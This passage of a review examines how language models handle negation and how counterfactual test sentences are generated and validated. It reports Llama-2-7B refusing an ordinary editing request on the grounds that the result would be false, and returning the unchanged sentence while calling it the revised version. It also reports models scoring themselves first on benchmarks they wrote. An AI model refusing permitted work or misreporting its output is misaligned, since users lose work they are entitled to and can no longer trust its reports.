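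Liu and colleagues also overstate how general the problem is. They write that all nine methods collapse on all four collections, but on Wiki-Counterfact, Llama gave the new word after "is not" in only 4.2% to 8.2% of cases, depending on the method. Edits succeeded less often there, at 65% to 78%, but this isn't enough to explain such a large drop.

A second test is better evidence that the edits only linked words, because it doesn't use negation. Liu and colleagues showed the edited models the full statement, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked whether it was true or false. On Multi-Counterfact, Llama edited with AlphaEdit completed the sentence with the new fact 95.6% of the time but answered "true" only 76.5% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%.

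A link between a name and a word would have this effect, because the word "true" isn't part of the link. The prompt may also have contributed, because an instruction to act as a strict fact-checker could encourage the model to say "false". To separate these causes, a tester could ask the same question about unedited facts that the model completes correctly. If the model confirms nearly all of them, the editing caused the gap for edited facts.

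### Answers drawn from a story

A model that answers questions about a text should change its answer when the text changes. Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, tested this by deleting the part of the text that supported the answer, changing that part so that the answer reversed, and rewording the question. They used CoQA, which has conversations about stories, and HotpotQA, which has questions that draw on two Wikipedia passages. In both, people had already marked the supporting passage.

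The table gives the results for 275 yes/no questions from CoQA. RoBERTa-large and text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, had the same accuracy on the original stories, but text-davinci-003 scored 11 points lower than RoBERTa-large on stories edited to reverse the answer.

| Model | Right on the original | Right on the edited story | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 78.2% | 58.9% | 41.5% |
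| XLNet-large | 90.2% | 68.7% | 59.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.2% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 94.2% | 61.5% | 56.7% |

Chaturvedi and colleagues call this a negation intervention, but only about 25 of the 275 edits simply added or removed "no" or "not". They avoided inserting these words because doing so often disrupted the story's flow and could have given the model a superficial clue. Most edits rewrote the passage. For the question "Was the house broken into?", the original story reports that someone had apparently kicked in a door. In the edited story, the door was open, "leaving the possibility that the killers had been invited in". The expected answer changes from "yes" to "no", although a careful reader might say the new story doesn't settle the question. The 159 HotpotQA edits changed details such as "American" to "Australian", so they don't test negation words.

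RoBERTa-large's results don't show that it handled a simple "not" much more easily than a rewritten passage. Chaturvedi and colleagues report that models generally did change their answers when an edit only added or removed "no" or "not", noting that such edits accounted for only 6 of RoBERTa-large's 73 failures to switch. But only 25 questions had such edits, so the model failed to switch on at least 24% of those it had first answered correctly, compared with about 29% for the other edits.

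Deleting the supporting text exposed a different fault. RoBERTa-large gave the expected answer to 77.3% of the CoQA questions with the supporting sentences present, and still gave it to 55.7% without them. The editing probably made this easier, because when the answer was a phrase such as "park", the team left it at the end of the story so that the model could still select it, as in "Alan works in an office. park." When they used GPT-3.5 to put the phrase into a full sentence instead, the model gave the original answer in 32.0% of cases. Some of these answers may also have been reasonable guesses, because many stories contain only one plausible place or colour.

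The team then retrained the models to answer "unknown" when the supporting text was missing. RoBERTa-large's rate of giving the original answer fell from 55.7% to 5.0%, and it stayed almost as low when the phrase appeared in a full sentence. BERT-base's rate rose to 36.3% in that case, so that model had probably learned in part to spot stray phrases. The retraining taught the models to notice missing evidence, but it did not significantly change their performance on the stories with reversed answers.

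The reworded questions helped show whether the models knew which description belonged to which object. The team wrote one-sentence stories such as "The blue car was standing in front of a red house" and asked about the colours. RoBERTa-large correctly answered 99.4% of the plain questions and 95.0% of the reworded ones, while BERT-large fell from 95.2% to 77.3%. BERT-base scored 50.0% on the plain questions by answering "no" every time. Some of the weaker models may therefore have failed on the edited stories because they couldn't track who did what, a problem that would cause errors with or without a negation.

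Larger models have since done better on a similar task. The largest models that Vrabcová and colleagues tested in 2025 usually gave opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. The edits in that test only added or removed a negation, so we can't tell from it how well they would handle stories rewritten as heavily as those of Chaturvedi and colleagues.

### Scores for generated text

The programs that researchers use to judge models can also mishandle negation. A metric such as BLEURT compares a translation or summary with a reference text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) gives an example in which BLEURT-20 scored a sentence at 0.67 although it negated the reference. If a missing "not" barely lowers the score, a translation system can reverse the meaning of a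 sentence with little penalty.

The DEMETR benchmark measures how much a metric's score falls after different kinds of damage to a translation. The sensitivity of one metric, BLEURT-20, was 0.05 for changing a number, 0.09 for replacing a word with its antonym, 0.14 for removing a noun, 0.15 for negation, 0.20 for replacing a name and 0.46 for shuffling the words. The metric reacted weakly to most small edits, so negation was not a special weakness. The larger problem is that it didn't weigh an edit by its effect on meaning. Its sensitivity to repeating a word several times, which the benchmark classes as a minor error, was 0.17, slightly higher than for negation, which reverses the sentence's meaning.

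Anschütz and colleagues trained a new metric, NegBLEURT, on sentence pairs that were either paraphrases or contradictions, some of which they made with a rule-based program that adds or removes "not". Its sensitivity to negation was 0.93, but its sensitivity to shuffled words was only 0.05. NegBLEURT isn't directly comparable to the original BLEURT, because the team built it from a much smaller version that was already poor at detecting swapped words. Its low sensitivity to shuffled words may therefore come from the smaller model rather than from the training on negation.

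NegBLEURT was also more sensitive to antonyms than BLEURT-20, scoring 0.38. Anschütz and colleagues take this as evidence that the metric had learned about contradiction in general and not just the presence of "not". But their training data included many false statements made by swapping in an antonym. When they trained a version without the source of those statements, its sensitivity fell to 0.10 for antonyms and 0.35 for negation. Removing that source also removed most of the training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the drop came from losing the antonym examples or from having less data. A more direct test would use pairs such as "The argument is valid" and "The argument is not invalid". A metric that had only learned to penalise an extra "not" would give these a low score, although they mean the same.

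Many newer studies ask a language model to grade answers instead of using a metric like BLEURT, but a model can also misgrade answers, in different ways. Elkins and Chun compared such judges with their human coders and found that the judges tended to record a refusal to take sides as a verdict for or against the act.

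## How are altered sentences made, by hand-written rules and by language models?

The altered sentences in the tests described so far came from three sources: people, programs that apply fixed grammatical rules, and language models. People can write an edit to fit a chosen answer, but they are slow. Rules make the same small change every time, but only in sentences that fit their patterns. Language models write more varied sentences, but don't always make the change the tester wanted.

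### Edits written by people

Gardner and colleagues (2020) proposed contrast sets, in which researchers edit each test example by hand to make a slightly different version with a different correct answer. Kaushik and colleagues (2020) had workers rewrite film reviews and inference examples in a similar way, then trained models on the results. Because people rewrite each sentence to fit a new answer, that answer serves as its label.

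Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) say in *Polyjuice* that each of Kaushik and colleagues' edits took four to five minutes. At that rate, writing the 105,048 negated questions that Yoon and colleagues kept would have taken 7,000 to 8,750 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

People also overlook possible edits. To reverse "It is great for kids", a worker may think of "not great" and miss "It is great for no one". Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) warn in *AutoCAD* that workers' edits can give models new superficial clues if they lack variety. This had already happened in natural language inference, where workers so often contradicted a sentence by adding "not" that models learned to treat the word as a sign of contradiction.

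### Inserting "not" by rule

A program can add "not" to a simple sentence in a fraction of a second. The table shows the steps for "She plays chess".

| Step | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the sentence | Labels each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to the others | "plays" is the main verb, in the present tense, and "She" is its subject |
| Look for a negation | Finds none | The program will add one |
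| Add an auxiliary verb | Picks the form of "do" that matches the tense and subject | "does" |
| Insert the cue | Puts "not" after the auxiliary | "does not" |
| Repair the main verb | Returns "plays" to its base form, because "does" now carries the tense | "She does not play chess." |

Anschütz and colleagues built a tool of this kind to make part of the training data for NegBLEURT. It parses sentences with spaCy, an open-source library for analysing text. When the main verb is a form of "be", the tool doesn't add "do". It negates the first auxiliary, as in "I won't be there", or "be" itself, as in "I'm not very hungry". The user chooses between contractions and full forms.

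The same steps go wrong on many ordinary sentences. The middle column below shows the result of inserting "not" without any further checks.

| Original | After inserting "not" | A natural contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody called. | Somebody did not call. | Nobody called. |
| She plays chess and sings. | She does not play chess and sings. | She does not both play chess and sing. |
| She ate some bread. | She did not eat some bread. | She did not eat any bread. |
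| He has already left. | He has not already left. | He has not left yet. |
| She does not play chess. | She does not not play chess. | She plays chess. |

"Somebody called" and "Somebody did not call" are both true if one friend called and another didn't. To reverse the original, the program would have to change the subject, not the verb, to produce "Nobody called". In the chess and singing example, the edit negates only the part about chess. If the woman doesn't sing, both versions are false, so they are contraries.

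"He has not already left" reverses "He has already left", but it sounds odd, and a model might respond to the odd wording. The rules in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* therefore replace "already" with "yet" and "some" with "any". Replacing "some" can also affect the meaning, because "She did not eat some bread" may mean that she left some of it. This replacement only works after the verb, since "Any guests did not call" is ungrammatical.

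Anschütz and colleagues' tool avoids double negation by checking the parse for a negation label. If it finds one, it removes the cue, so "I have never been to Paris" becomes "I have been to Paris". A tester measuring the effect of adding "not" should keep pairs made by removing a negation separate, because Hartmann and colleagues found that a model can respond very differently to the two kinds of edit. The tool is more likely to mishandle "Nobody called", because a parser may label "nobody" only as the subject. The tool would then treat the sentence as affirmative and produce "Nobody did not call", which means that everybody called.

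Anschütz and colleagues limited such problems by running the tool only on easy sentences, which came from online reviews, contained an auxiliary verb and had at most 33 words. This gave them 2,110 negated examples. They used a language model, PEGASUS, to write the paraphrases in the same dataset, probably because no short list of rules can reword a sentence and keep its meaning.

*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* also restricts which sentences it alters. It leaves out questions and removes a negation only if the cue is "not", "n't" or "never", is the only cue in the sentence, and modifies the main verb. Removing a cue also requires changes elsewhere in the sentence. "Yet" becomes "already", "any" becomes "some", and a "but" that joins two clauses becomes "and". For example, "He did not train, but he won" becomes "He trained, and he won".

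They inspected 100 of the resulting sentences and found that the rules had correctly reversed 96. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could be about 2% to 10%. At 4%, about 256,000 of the roughly 6.4 million sentences in their collection would be wrong. They accepted this because they wanted the sentences for training, and a model can learn from mostly correct data. In a test, each wrong sentence would wrongly raise or lower a model's score.

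### Rules for negating a question

To negate a question, the program must also find the part that asks for the answer. For example, "What is the capital of the country where she lives?" has two verbs. Negating the first gives "What is not the capital of the country where she lives?", which rules out one city. Negating the second gives "What is the capital of the country where she does not live?", which asks about a different country.

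Yoon and colleagues mostly solved this with information that came with the questions. GQA, one of their two collections of questions about images, stores each question as a series of steps ending with the request for the answer. Other collections provide a similar breakdown. PopQA doesn't, so for its questions the team used the sentence structure and the subject's known name.

They then used spaCy to find the verb and its auxiliary. If the question already had an auxiliary or a form of "be", the program put "not" next to it, as in "What is not the capital of India?" Otherwise it added "do", "does" or "did". "Never" and "by no means" don't need the extra verb, so the program could leave the original verb unchanged, as in "Who never influenced the field of work of Vail Thorne?"

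A second program checked that the negation was the only difference between the questions in each pair, that it applied to the intended verb, and that any relative clause was unchanged. The team excluded questions whose structure was unclear or that the rules didn't cover.

These rules produced few grammatical errors. GPT-5.6 Luna, which screened the drafts, flagged 1,229 of 126,756 as ungrammatical, or just under 1%. Three members of the team checked a sample of 240, and all three accepted the grammar of 237. Some grammatical sentences still sound unnatural, such as "What is not the capital of India?"

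This control reduced coverage. The team made four drafts of each question, so the number of questions that passed the selection and the rules is the number of drafts divided by four. For PopQA, where most questions have a simple form, 11,369 of 14,267 questions passed, or 80%. For GQA, 5,278 of 12,578 passed, or 42%, partly because the team kept only questions that ask for an open answer. For SynthWorlds, whose questions combine several facts, 280 of 1,200 passed, or 23%. The test therefore contains a larger share of simple questions than its sources do, and a model's score on it may not apply to complicated ones.

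### Polyjuice, a model trained to edit

Polyjuice, released by Wu and colleagues in 2021, is a version of GPT-2 trained further on pairs of similar sentences. The user gives it a sentence and can add one of eight codes for the type of change. For "A dog is embraced by the woman", the code "negation" gives "A dog is not embraced by the woman", and "quantifier" changes "A dog is" to "Three dogs are". "Delete" removes a short phrase, and the other codes insert phrases, replace or move words, or change the sentence's grammatical structure.

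Wu and colleagues turned each training pair into a single text with the parts below, separated by special markers.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | It is great for kids. |
| Code | negation |
| New sentence with blanks | It is ___ great for ___. |
| Words for the blanks, in order | "not", "children" |

GPT-2 predicts each word from the ones before it, so training on these texts teaches it to continue a sentence with a code, then a version of the sentence with blanks, and finally the missing words. A user can supply only the sentence and let the model generate the rest, or can also supply the code to specify the kind of change and the blanks to specify where it goes.

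The training data came from six collections of paired sentences, plus pairs of similar sentences that the team found in other datasets, for a total of 186,451 pairs. The team made several training texts from each pair, with blanks that covered only the changed words, a whole phrase or the entire sentence. This produced 657,144 training texts.

The example in the table shows a limit on the user's control, since it replaces "kids" with "children" as well as adding "not". When a pair contained several changes, a program labeled it with the code for the change that altered the meaning most. Polyjuice therefore learned that "negation" may come with other edits. The program also used the "negation" code for changes to words such as "supposedly". It used each pair in both directions, so the code covers removing a negation as well as adding one.

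Wu and colleagues found that the codes made the model up to 42% more successful at producing the requested type of change, and negation was among the types that gained most. Models without codes filled the blank in "It is ___ great for kids" with "also" or "fun and", which fit but don't reverse the sentence's meaning.

To check fluency, the team generated three edits for each of 300 sentences and asked crowd workers whether a native speaker was likely to have written them. An automatic filter had already removed edits to which GPT-2 assigned a much lower probability than the original. Even so, the workers said yes to only 78% of the edits to film reviews, 76% of those to questions and 86% of those to inference sentences.

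Workers had to label each edit because Polyjuice doesn't supply the correct answer for a new sentence. Depending on the task, they gave 40% to 63% of the edits the same label as the original. Wu and colleagues built contrast sets from the remaining edits. The table shows how the best available model for each task performed on these contrast sets.

| Task | Right on the originals | Right on the edits | Right on both |
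|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.8% | 84.9% | 76.1% |
| Natural language inference | 91.6% | 72.3% | 56.4% |
| Duplicate questions | 87.5% | 75.3% | 61.1% |

On Gardner and colleagues' hand-written sets, accuracy fell by an average of 9.8 points, and models answered both versions correctly about 64% of the time. Wu and colleagues concluded that Polyjuice can replace the experts, with about 70% less human effort than writing the edits from scratch. Saving that effort is an advantage, but a similar fall in accuracy is weak evidence that the edits are of similar quality, because strange wording and wrong labels would also lower a model's score. The two sets of figures also come from different tasks and models.

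### Choosing the answer first

Other generators start from the label the new sentence should have. Madaan, Padhi and colleagues (2021), in *Generate Your Counterfactuals*, developed one named GYC, which also uses GPT-2 but leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It alters the internal values that GPT-2 stores for the words it has processed so far, in two stages. First it adjusts these values until GPT-2 reproduces the original sentence. Then it adjusts them further, so that the output moves towards a condition such as "positive sentiment" while staying close to the original. It does this by maximising

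$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_p \mathcal{L}_p + \lambda_r \mathcal{L}_r + \lambda_H \mathcal{L}_H$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the log-probability of the original sentence, $\mathcal{L}_r$ is higher when the output meets the condition, and $\mathcal{L}_H$ is higher when the outputs vary more. The weights $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_H$ are zero in the first stage. In the second stage they increase and $\lambda_p$ falls.

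Given positive sentiment as the condition, Madaan and colleagues' GYC changed "I am very disappointed with the service" to "I am very pleased to get a good service". Given a change of place, it changed "My friend lives in beautiful London" to "My friend lives in majestic downtown Chicago", but also to "My friend lives in gorgeous London", which replaces the adjective instead of the place. Madaan and colleagues didn't use negation as a condition. A tester could aim for the opposite sentiment, but GYC can produce it without adding "not", as in the first example.

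They compared GYC with CheckList, which fills templates and swaps words from lists. The flip rate is the share of outputs that a separate classifier put in a different class from the original. The similarity score, also computed by a model, measures how much of the original meaning the output keeps.

| Texts | CheckList, flip rate | GYC, flip rate | CheckList, similarity | GYC, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
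| Encyclopedia entries | 24.0% | 72.1% | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| News | 27.3% | 42.8% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Restaurant and shop reviews | 4.0% | 70.3% | 0.85 | 0.61 |

GYC changed the class much more often, though it preserved the rest of the sentence less well. But this comparison underrates word lists, because many of CheckList's swaps aren't meant to change the class. Changing the name of a person or city leaves a review just as positive, so a flip rate of 4% may be close to ideal for such edits. Word lists can also reverse sentiment if the tester chooses opposites. Madaan and colleagues themselves show substitution turning "disappointed" into "pleased".

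Wen and colleagues' system, AutoCAD, uses the same idea to create training data. It trains a classifier on the original task, finds the words that most affect the classifier's output, and blanks them out. A second model then fills the blanks to fit a chosen label. For example, given the premise "A group of men riding bicycles in a line" and the label "contradiction", it changed the hypothesis "The men riding together" to "The men riding horses". The system keeps an edit only if the classifier also assigns it the chosen label.

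This means people don't have to label the results, but the labels are only as reliable as the classifier. If the classifier had learned that "not" means contradiction, it would accept intended contradictions that contain "not" even when the sentences didn't conflict. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier learns such shortcuts from the data. They tried to reduce the effect by using only examples that it had labeled correctly, but a shortcut can also lead to a correct label.

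### NegVerse, a generator for negation

*Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences* (Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki, 2024) presents NegVerse, a system designed to produce forms of negation that rule-based tools neglect, such as affixes and words like "no". It combines rules with a language model. The rules use the sentence's parse to choose words or phrases that a negation could plausibly change, including verbs, adjectives and some nouns, and replace them with blanks. The model then fills the blanks.

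Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki also used GPT-2, with a format borrowed from Polyjuice. Instead of retraining the model, they used prompt tuning, which learns a few extra vectors that go in front of the input. This method needs little data, and they had only 362 training sentences, 173 with negations outside the verb and 189 with negative affixes. Llama 2 had generated 130 of the affix examples.

A filter then removes duplicates and any output that differs too much from the original, and a separate program looks for a negation cue. When "were" was blanked out of "They were cooking dinner and serving it to their guests", NegVerse filled the blank with "weren't", "were not" and "didn't care for". Polyjuice produced "They cook cooking dinner" and a rambling sentence about the kitchen and the dining room.

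Finding a negation cue isn't enough to show that a sentence contradicts the original. The third NegVerse output, "They didn't care for cooking dinner", has a cue, but people who don't care for cooking may still have cooked dinner. "They weren't cooking dinner and serving it to their guests" is ambiguous, since it could mean that they were doing neither or that they were doing at most one of the two.

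Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki compared NegVerse with Polyjuice on five datasets. NegVerse's outputs were closer to the original sentences on all five. For example, when each blank covered one word, NegVerse changed an average of about 20% of the characters in a set of picture captions, while Polyjuice changed about 27%. The two systems' fluency scores, which came from a trained model, were almost the same.

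The NegVerse paper also claims that the system's negations are more diverse, but its measurements don't establish this. Polyjuice was more diverse on every dataset as measured by Self-BLEU, which measures how many words the outputs for a sentence have in common. Some of Polyjuice's variety came from unrelated additions like the dining room, so more diversity isn't always better. Supporting the claim would require counting how many forms of negation each system used and how many of the results were correct. The paper also reports that some expected affix forms were missing, and that blanks at the end of a sentence often led to grammatical nonsense.

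### Rules against a prompted model

A tester can ask a large language model to make the edit. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) compared this with older methods in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, although for a different kind of edit. They wanted to know whether a program that detects abusive comments gives harmless comments a worse score for mentioning a particular group. Testing this requires a version of each comment that doesn't mention the group but is otherwise similar and still harmless.

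One study tested four methods on 200 comments that mentioned Islam. The first deleted every word on a list of related terms. The second replaced each term with a Christian equivalent. The third used Polyjuice, with the listed terms blanked out in half of its attempts. The fourth gave LaMDA, a Google chat model with 137 billion parameters, a few examples of rewriting and the instruction "make this not about Muslims". Polyjuice and LaMDA each made up to 16 attempts at each comment, and automatic filters picked the best.

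Three of the researchers rated the results. A good edit had to be fluent, contain no direct or indirect reference to Islam, and stay harmless and reasonably close to the original. Since Polyjuice and LaMDA didn't produce a usable edit for every comment, the last column gives the good edits as a share of all 200.

| Method | Edits rated | Fluent | No reference left | Good edits | Good edits, of all 200 comments |
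|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete listed words | 200 | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Replace listed words | 200 | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 162 | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Prompted LaMDA | 191 | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% | 59.5% |

The simple word list clearly worked best. Polyjuice did badly mainly because it has no control code for removing a topic. A user can mark where it should write with a blank, but can't specify what it should avoid. In one comment, it changed "Muslim" to "islandic".

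The word list succeeded partly because of the topic. Most Islamic terms have an obvious Christian counterpart, but "transgender athletes" does not. "Cisgender athletes" is fluent, but people rarely use the phrase except when discussing transgender athletes. On three other topics, the two methods were about equal.

| Topic | Replace listed words | Prompted LaMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 50.0% | 48.5% |
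| Transgender people | 35.0% | 36.4% |
| Judaism | 50.0% | 50.5% |

The word-list figures here come from only 20 comments per topic, so each has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and the close agreement between the columns is partly luck.

LaMDA could also have done better with a different filter, because it could often write a good edit and the main weakness was in selecting it. Across all four topics, its top-ranked edit failed for 200 comments, but one rater found a plausible alternative further down the list for 105 of them. Choosing those alternatives would have raised its success rate from about 48% to 75%.

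The ratings may have slightly favored one side. The raters didn't see which method had produced an edit, but they could probably have guessed, because the two word-list methods lowercased everything in the published examples.

LaMDA's good edits lowered the abuse detector's score by an average of 0.15, compared with 0.08 for replacement, but the averages come from different sets of comments because each includes only that method's good edits. Replacing another religion with Christianity still leaves a comment about religion, so replacement can't test whether the detector gives higher scores to religious comments in general. LaMDA sometimes changed the subject completely, for example by replacing "born transgender" with "born left-handed".

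For negation, these results suggest that rules should do well when the edit has an obvious form, such as adding "not" to "The door is open", and that a prompted model should be more useful when a sentence needs several coordinated changes. But the edits in these results removed a topic and were meant to keep the abuse labels the same, whereas a negation edit reverses a statement and usually needs to change the answer.

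### Asking a model to add or remove "not"

*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* tried Llama-2 and GPT-4 before settling on rules. Several prompts told the models to change only the negation, but the models kept making other changes that preserved the original meaning.

One sentence was "Large amounts of heat are wasted when the boiler is not insulated". When asked to remove "not", Llama-2-7B, the smallest version, refused, replying that the sentence didn't make sense. When asked to remove any negation, it replied that heat is always conserved and so can't be wasted, and it produced a sentence in favour of insulation. When asked to remove the negation cue, fix the grammar and change nothing else, it returned the original sentence and called it the revised version.

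ChatGPT didn't object, but it made a different mistake. Asked to remove "n't" from a sentence about a speech recognition system that "skips words that it can't identify", it changed "can't" to "cannot". This followed the instruction literally but left the meaning unchanged. Asked in a second prompt to remove any negation cue, ChatGPT still left "cannot" in place.

The researchers suspected that training models to be truthful had made them reluctant to write false statements. This explanation fits the boiler example, where removing "not" produces a false claim, but it fits the speech recognition example less well, because ChatGPT raised no objection. Presenting the task as writing false statements for a test, or dialogue for a character who is wrong, would help distinguish reluctance from a failure to make the edit.

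The rules would have skipped both of these sentences, so the examples also don't show that the rules would have done better. The rules handle only a negation of the main verb, and here the negation belongs to a subordinate clause ("when the boiler is not insulated" and "that it can't identify"). Their 96% success rate comes from the easier sentences they can handle, and the researchers give no success rate for the models.

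They also chose rules because they had millions of sentences to reverse and couldn't afford to run even the larger versions of Llama-2 on them. The cost would hardly matter for a test of a few hundred items.

Llama-2 and GPT-4 date from 2023, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how 2026 models would handle the same requests. Test writers still use both methods. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 double their list of hand-written questions, while Yoon and colleagues used rules to write their questions and a language model to screen them.

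### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods on what a tester needs from an altered sentence.

| Method | Control over the edit | Variety | Fluency | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Good, with clear instructions | Wide, but writers repeat favourite edits | Usually natural | The writer |
| Rules | Exact | Only the programmed forms | Grammatical, sometimes odd | Logic, if the sentence has a suitable form |
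| Polyjuice and NegVerse | Type and position, often with extra changes | Wider than rules | Uneven | People must add it |
| GYC and AutoCAD | The label, but not the wording | Wide | Uneven | A classifier |
| Prompted model | Any request, but the model may not follow it | Potentially the widest | Usually natural | The request or the model, subject to checking |

Rules have an advantage in the last column only for certain tests. If adding "not" is sure to reverse the answer, nobody needs to label the new version, but in other tests, such as sentiment tests, the answer may stay the same. Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki say of their own system that a negation can reverse a label or preserve it, depending on the task.

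A tester can also combine the methods, using a model to propose edits and rules to reject bad ones. A program that compares the two versions word by word, as Yoon and colleagues' does, would reject the boiler sentence that came back unchanged. A search for remaining cues would find "cannot". The word-by-word comparison would also reject "didn't care for cooking dinner" if the tester allowed only "not" and the grammatical changes it requires. But the same restriction would reject "Nobody called" as a negation of "Somebody called", so a tester who wants varied negations has to allow bigger changes and then check what each new sentence means.

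## How can a machine-written counterfactual be trusted as a test?

A tester can rely on machine-written edits only after finding out how many are wrong and how the wrong ones affect the score. If one edit in ten fails to reverse the correct answer, a model that responds correctly to 95% of the sound edits can score only 86% overall. People can find the bad edits by hand. A second language model is faster, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the edits.

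### What makes an edit good

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, reviewed 66 studies and described four qualities that researchers usually want. Each edit should be valid, small and fluent, and a set of edits should be varied. For $N$ edited sentences $c_i$ with intended labels $y_i'$,

$$\text{validity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{f}(c_i) = y_i'\right]$$

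Here $\hat{f}$ is the labeler, which may be a person, a trained classifier or a vote among several models. The choice matters. *iFlip* (2026), for example, presents a generator meant to explain a model's decisions, and it measures validity by how often that same model changes its prediction. This makes sense for an explanation, but it would make a test circular, because every "valid" edit would be one on which the model had changed its answer.

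Researchers measure the size of an edit by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sentence into the other, or by comparing vectors that represent the two meanings. Counting changes suits negation better, because a good negation changes the meaning a lot and the wording very little. Researchers measure variety by averaging the distance between all pairs of edits made from the same sentence.

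The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which a language model such as GPT-2 calculates from the probability of each of the $n$ tokens $t_i$ given the ones before it:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely ones. But a sentence can be unpredictable and still be good English. When Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki compared their negation generator with Polyjuice on one dataset, their generator had a perplexity of 404 and Polyjuice had 249. Lower perplexity is better, so this measure favoured Polyjuice, but the two systems' fluency scores were almost equal.

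These qualities also conflict. The survey notes that keeping edits small usually lowers the share that change the label. It also warns against comparing one generator's filtered output with another's unfiltered output. If a generator uses GPT-2 to discard improbable sentences, the rest will score well on a fluency measure based on GPT-2.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) shows how severe the first conflict can be. It asked models to alter a case so that their own decision would change. On an income dataset, 97% of the edits changed the decision when the models could edit without limit, but only 36% did when the prompt asked for a minimal change. More capable models had no clear advantage. Negation may suffer less from this problem because adding "not" doesn't require finding the point where the decision flips, whereas a minimal change to an income record has to land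 just past that point.

A low validity figure can also come from the way researchers set the task. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, had six models make the smallest realistic change to a medical exam case that would make a different option correct, then answer the new version. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) counted as valid. In one valid attempt, raising a patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg doubled the correct dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. But the team always chose as the target the first option that differed from the original answer. If that had been 30 units, the patient would have had to weigh 1 kg. An attempt also failed if the model wrote a sound edit but then answered the new version wrongly, so the 25.3% doesn't measure the quality of the edits alone. No doctor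 checked the results, and GPT-4o mini, one of the six models, made 837 of the 900 plausibility judgements.

### How bad edits change the score

Let $v$ be the share of edits that truly reverse the correct answer. Suppose that a model changes its answer on a share $s$ of these and on a share $f$ of the rest, where it should have kept its answer. The tester, who treats every edit as valid, observes the rate

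$$p = vs + (1-v)f$$

With $v = 0.90$, $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$, the observed rate is $0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86$. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 edits.

| | Model changes its answer | Model keeps its answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit reverses the correct answer | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Edit doesn't reverse it | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The model appears to fail 140 times, but it is right to keep its answer in 95 of those cases, so about two thirds of its apparent failures are errors in the test.

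A hand-checked sample can correct the estimate. Suppose people check 200 randomly chosen edits and find that 180 are valid, which gives $v = 0.90$. The model's answers to the 20 bad edits give a rough value for $f$. Rearranging the formula,

$$s = \frac{p - (1-v)f}{v} = \frac{0.86 - 0.005}{0.90} = 0.95$$

With 200 checked edits, the margin of error on $v$ is about 4 percentage points. In this example, a one-point error in $v$ shifts $s$ by about one point in the opposite direction, so the true value of $s$ could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%, even if we knew $p$ exactly. Errors in $f$ matter less, since a 20-point error would shift $s$ by about 2 points.

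The tester can estimate $s$ more precisely with the same 200 checks. Scoring the model only on the 180 edits that passed gives a margin of about 3 points. The margin falls to about 2 points if the tester instead checks 100 of the 860 edits where the model changed its answer and 100 of the 140 where it kept it, then scales the results up to the size of each group. Most of the bad edits are among the 140, so checking 100 of those gives a good estimate of how many there are. The checkers shouldn't know which group an edit came from, because this could influence their judgement.

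All of these calculations assume that the human checkers are right. But careful readers can disagree about whether, for example, "What is never the capital of India?" simply reverses the original question, so $v$ depends partly on how strict the checkers are.

### When the generator and the model make the same mistake

Bad edits can also raise a score. Adding "not" to "Is it correct that you were there?" usually leaves the answer unchanged, because people use "Is it not correct that you were there?" to seek agreement. A generator that treats every "not" as a literal negation would label the edited question with the opposite answer. If the model under test also treats the "not" literally, it is marked right for changing its answer, while a model that follows the everyday meaning is marked wrong.

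Suppose all the bad edits in the example are like this, and the literal model changes its answer on 95% of them. Its observed rate is then $0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.95 = 0.95$. The other model does equally well on the valid edits but scores 86%. Inserting a harmless word such as "very" wouldn't reveal the problem, because the literal model may keep its answer after such an edit. So $f$ in the correction has to be measured on the bad edits themselves.

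Studies of other tasks suggest that models benefit from tests they write. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that in machine translation, a model gained an advantage both from writing the texts and from grading the translations. Together these were enough for each model to rank itself first. Asking for more diverse texts didn't remove the advantage, because each model kept to its own style. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models generally did better on benchmarks they generated themselves. Neither study isolated negation, so the size of the advantage in a negation test is unknown.

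### Choosing edits after seeing the answers

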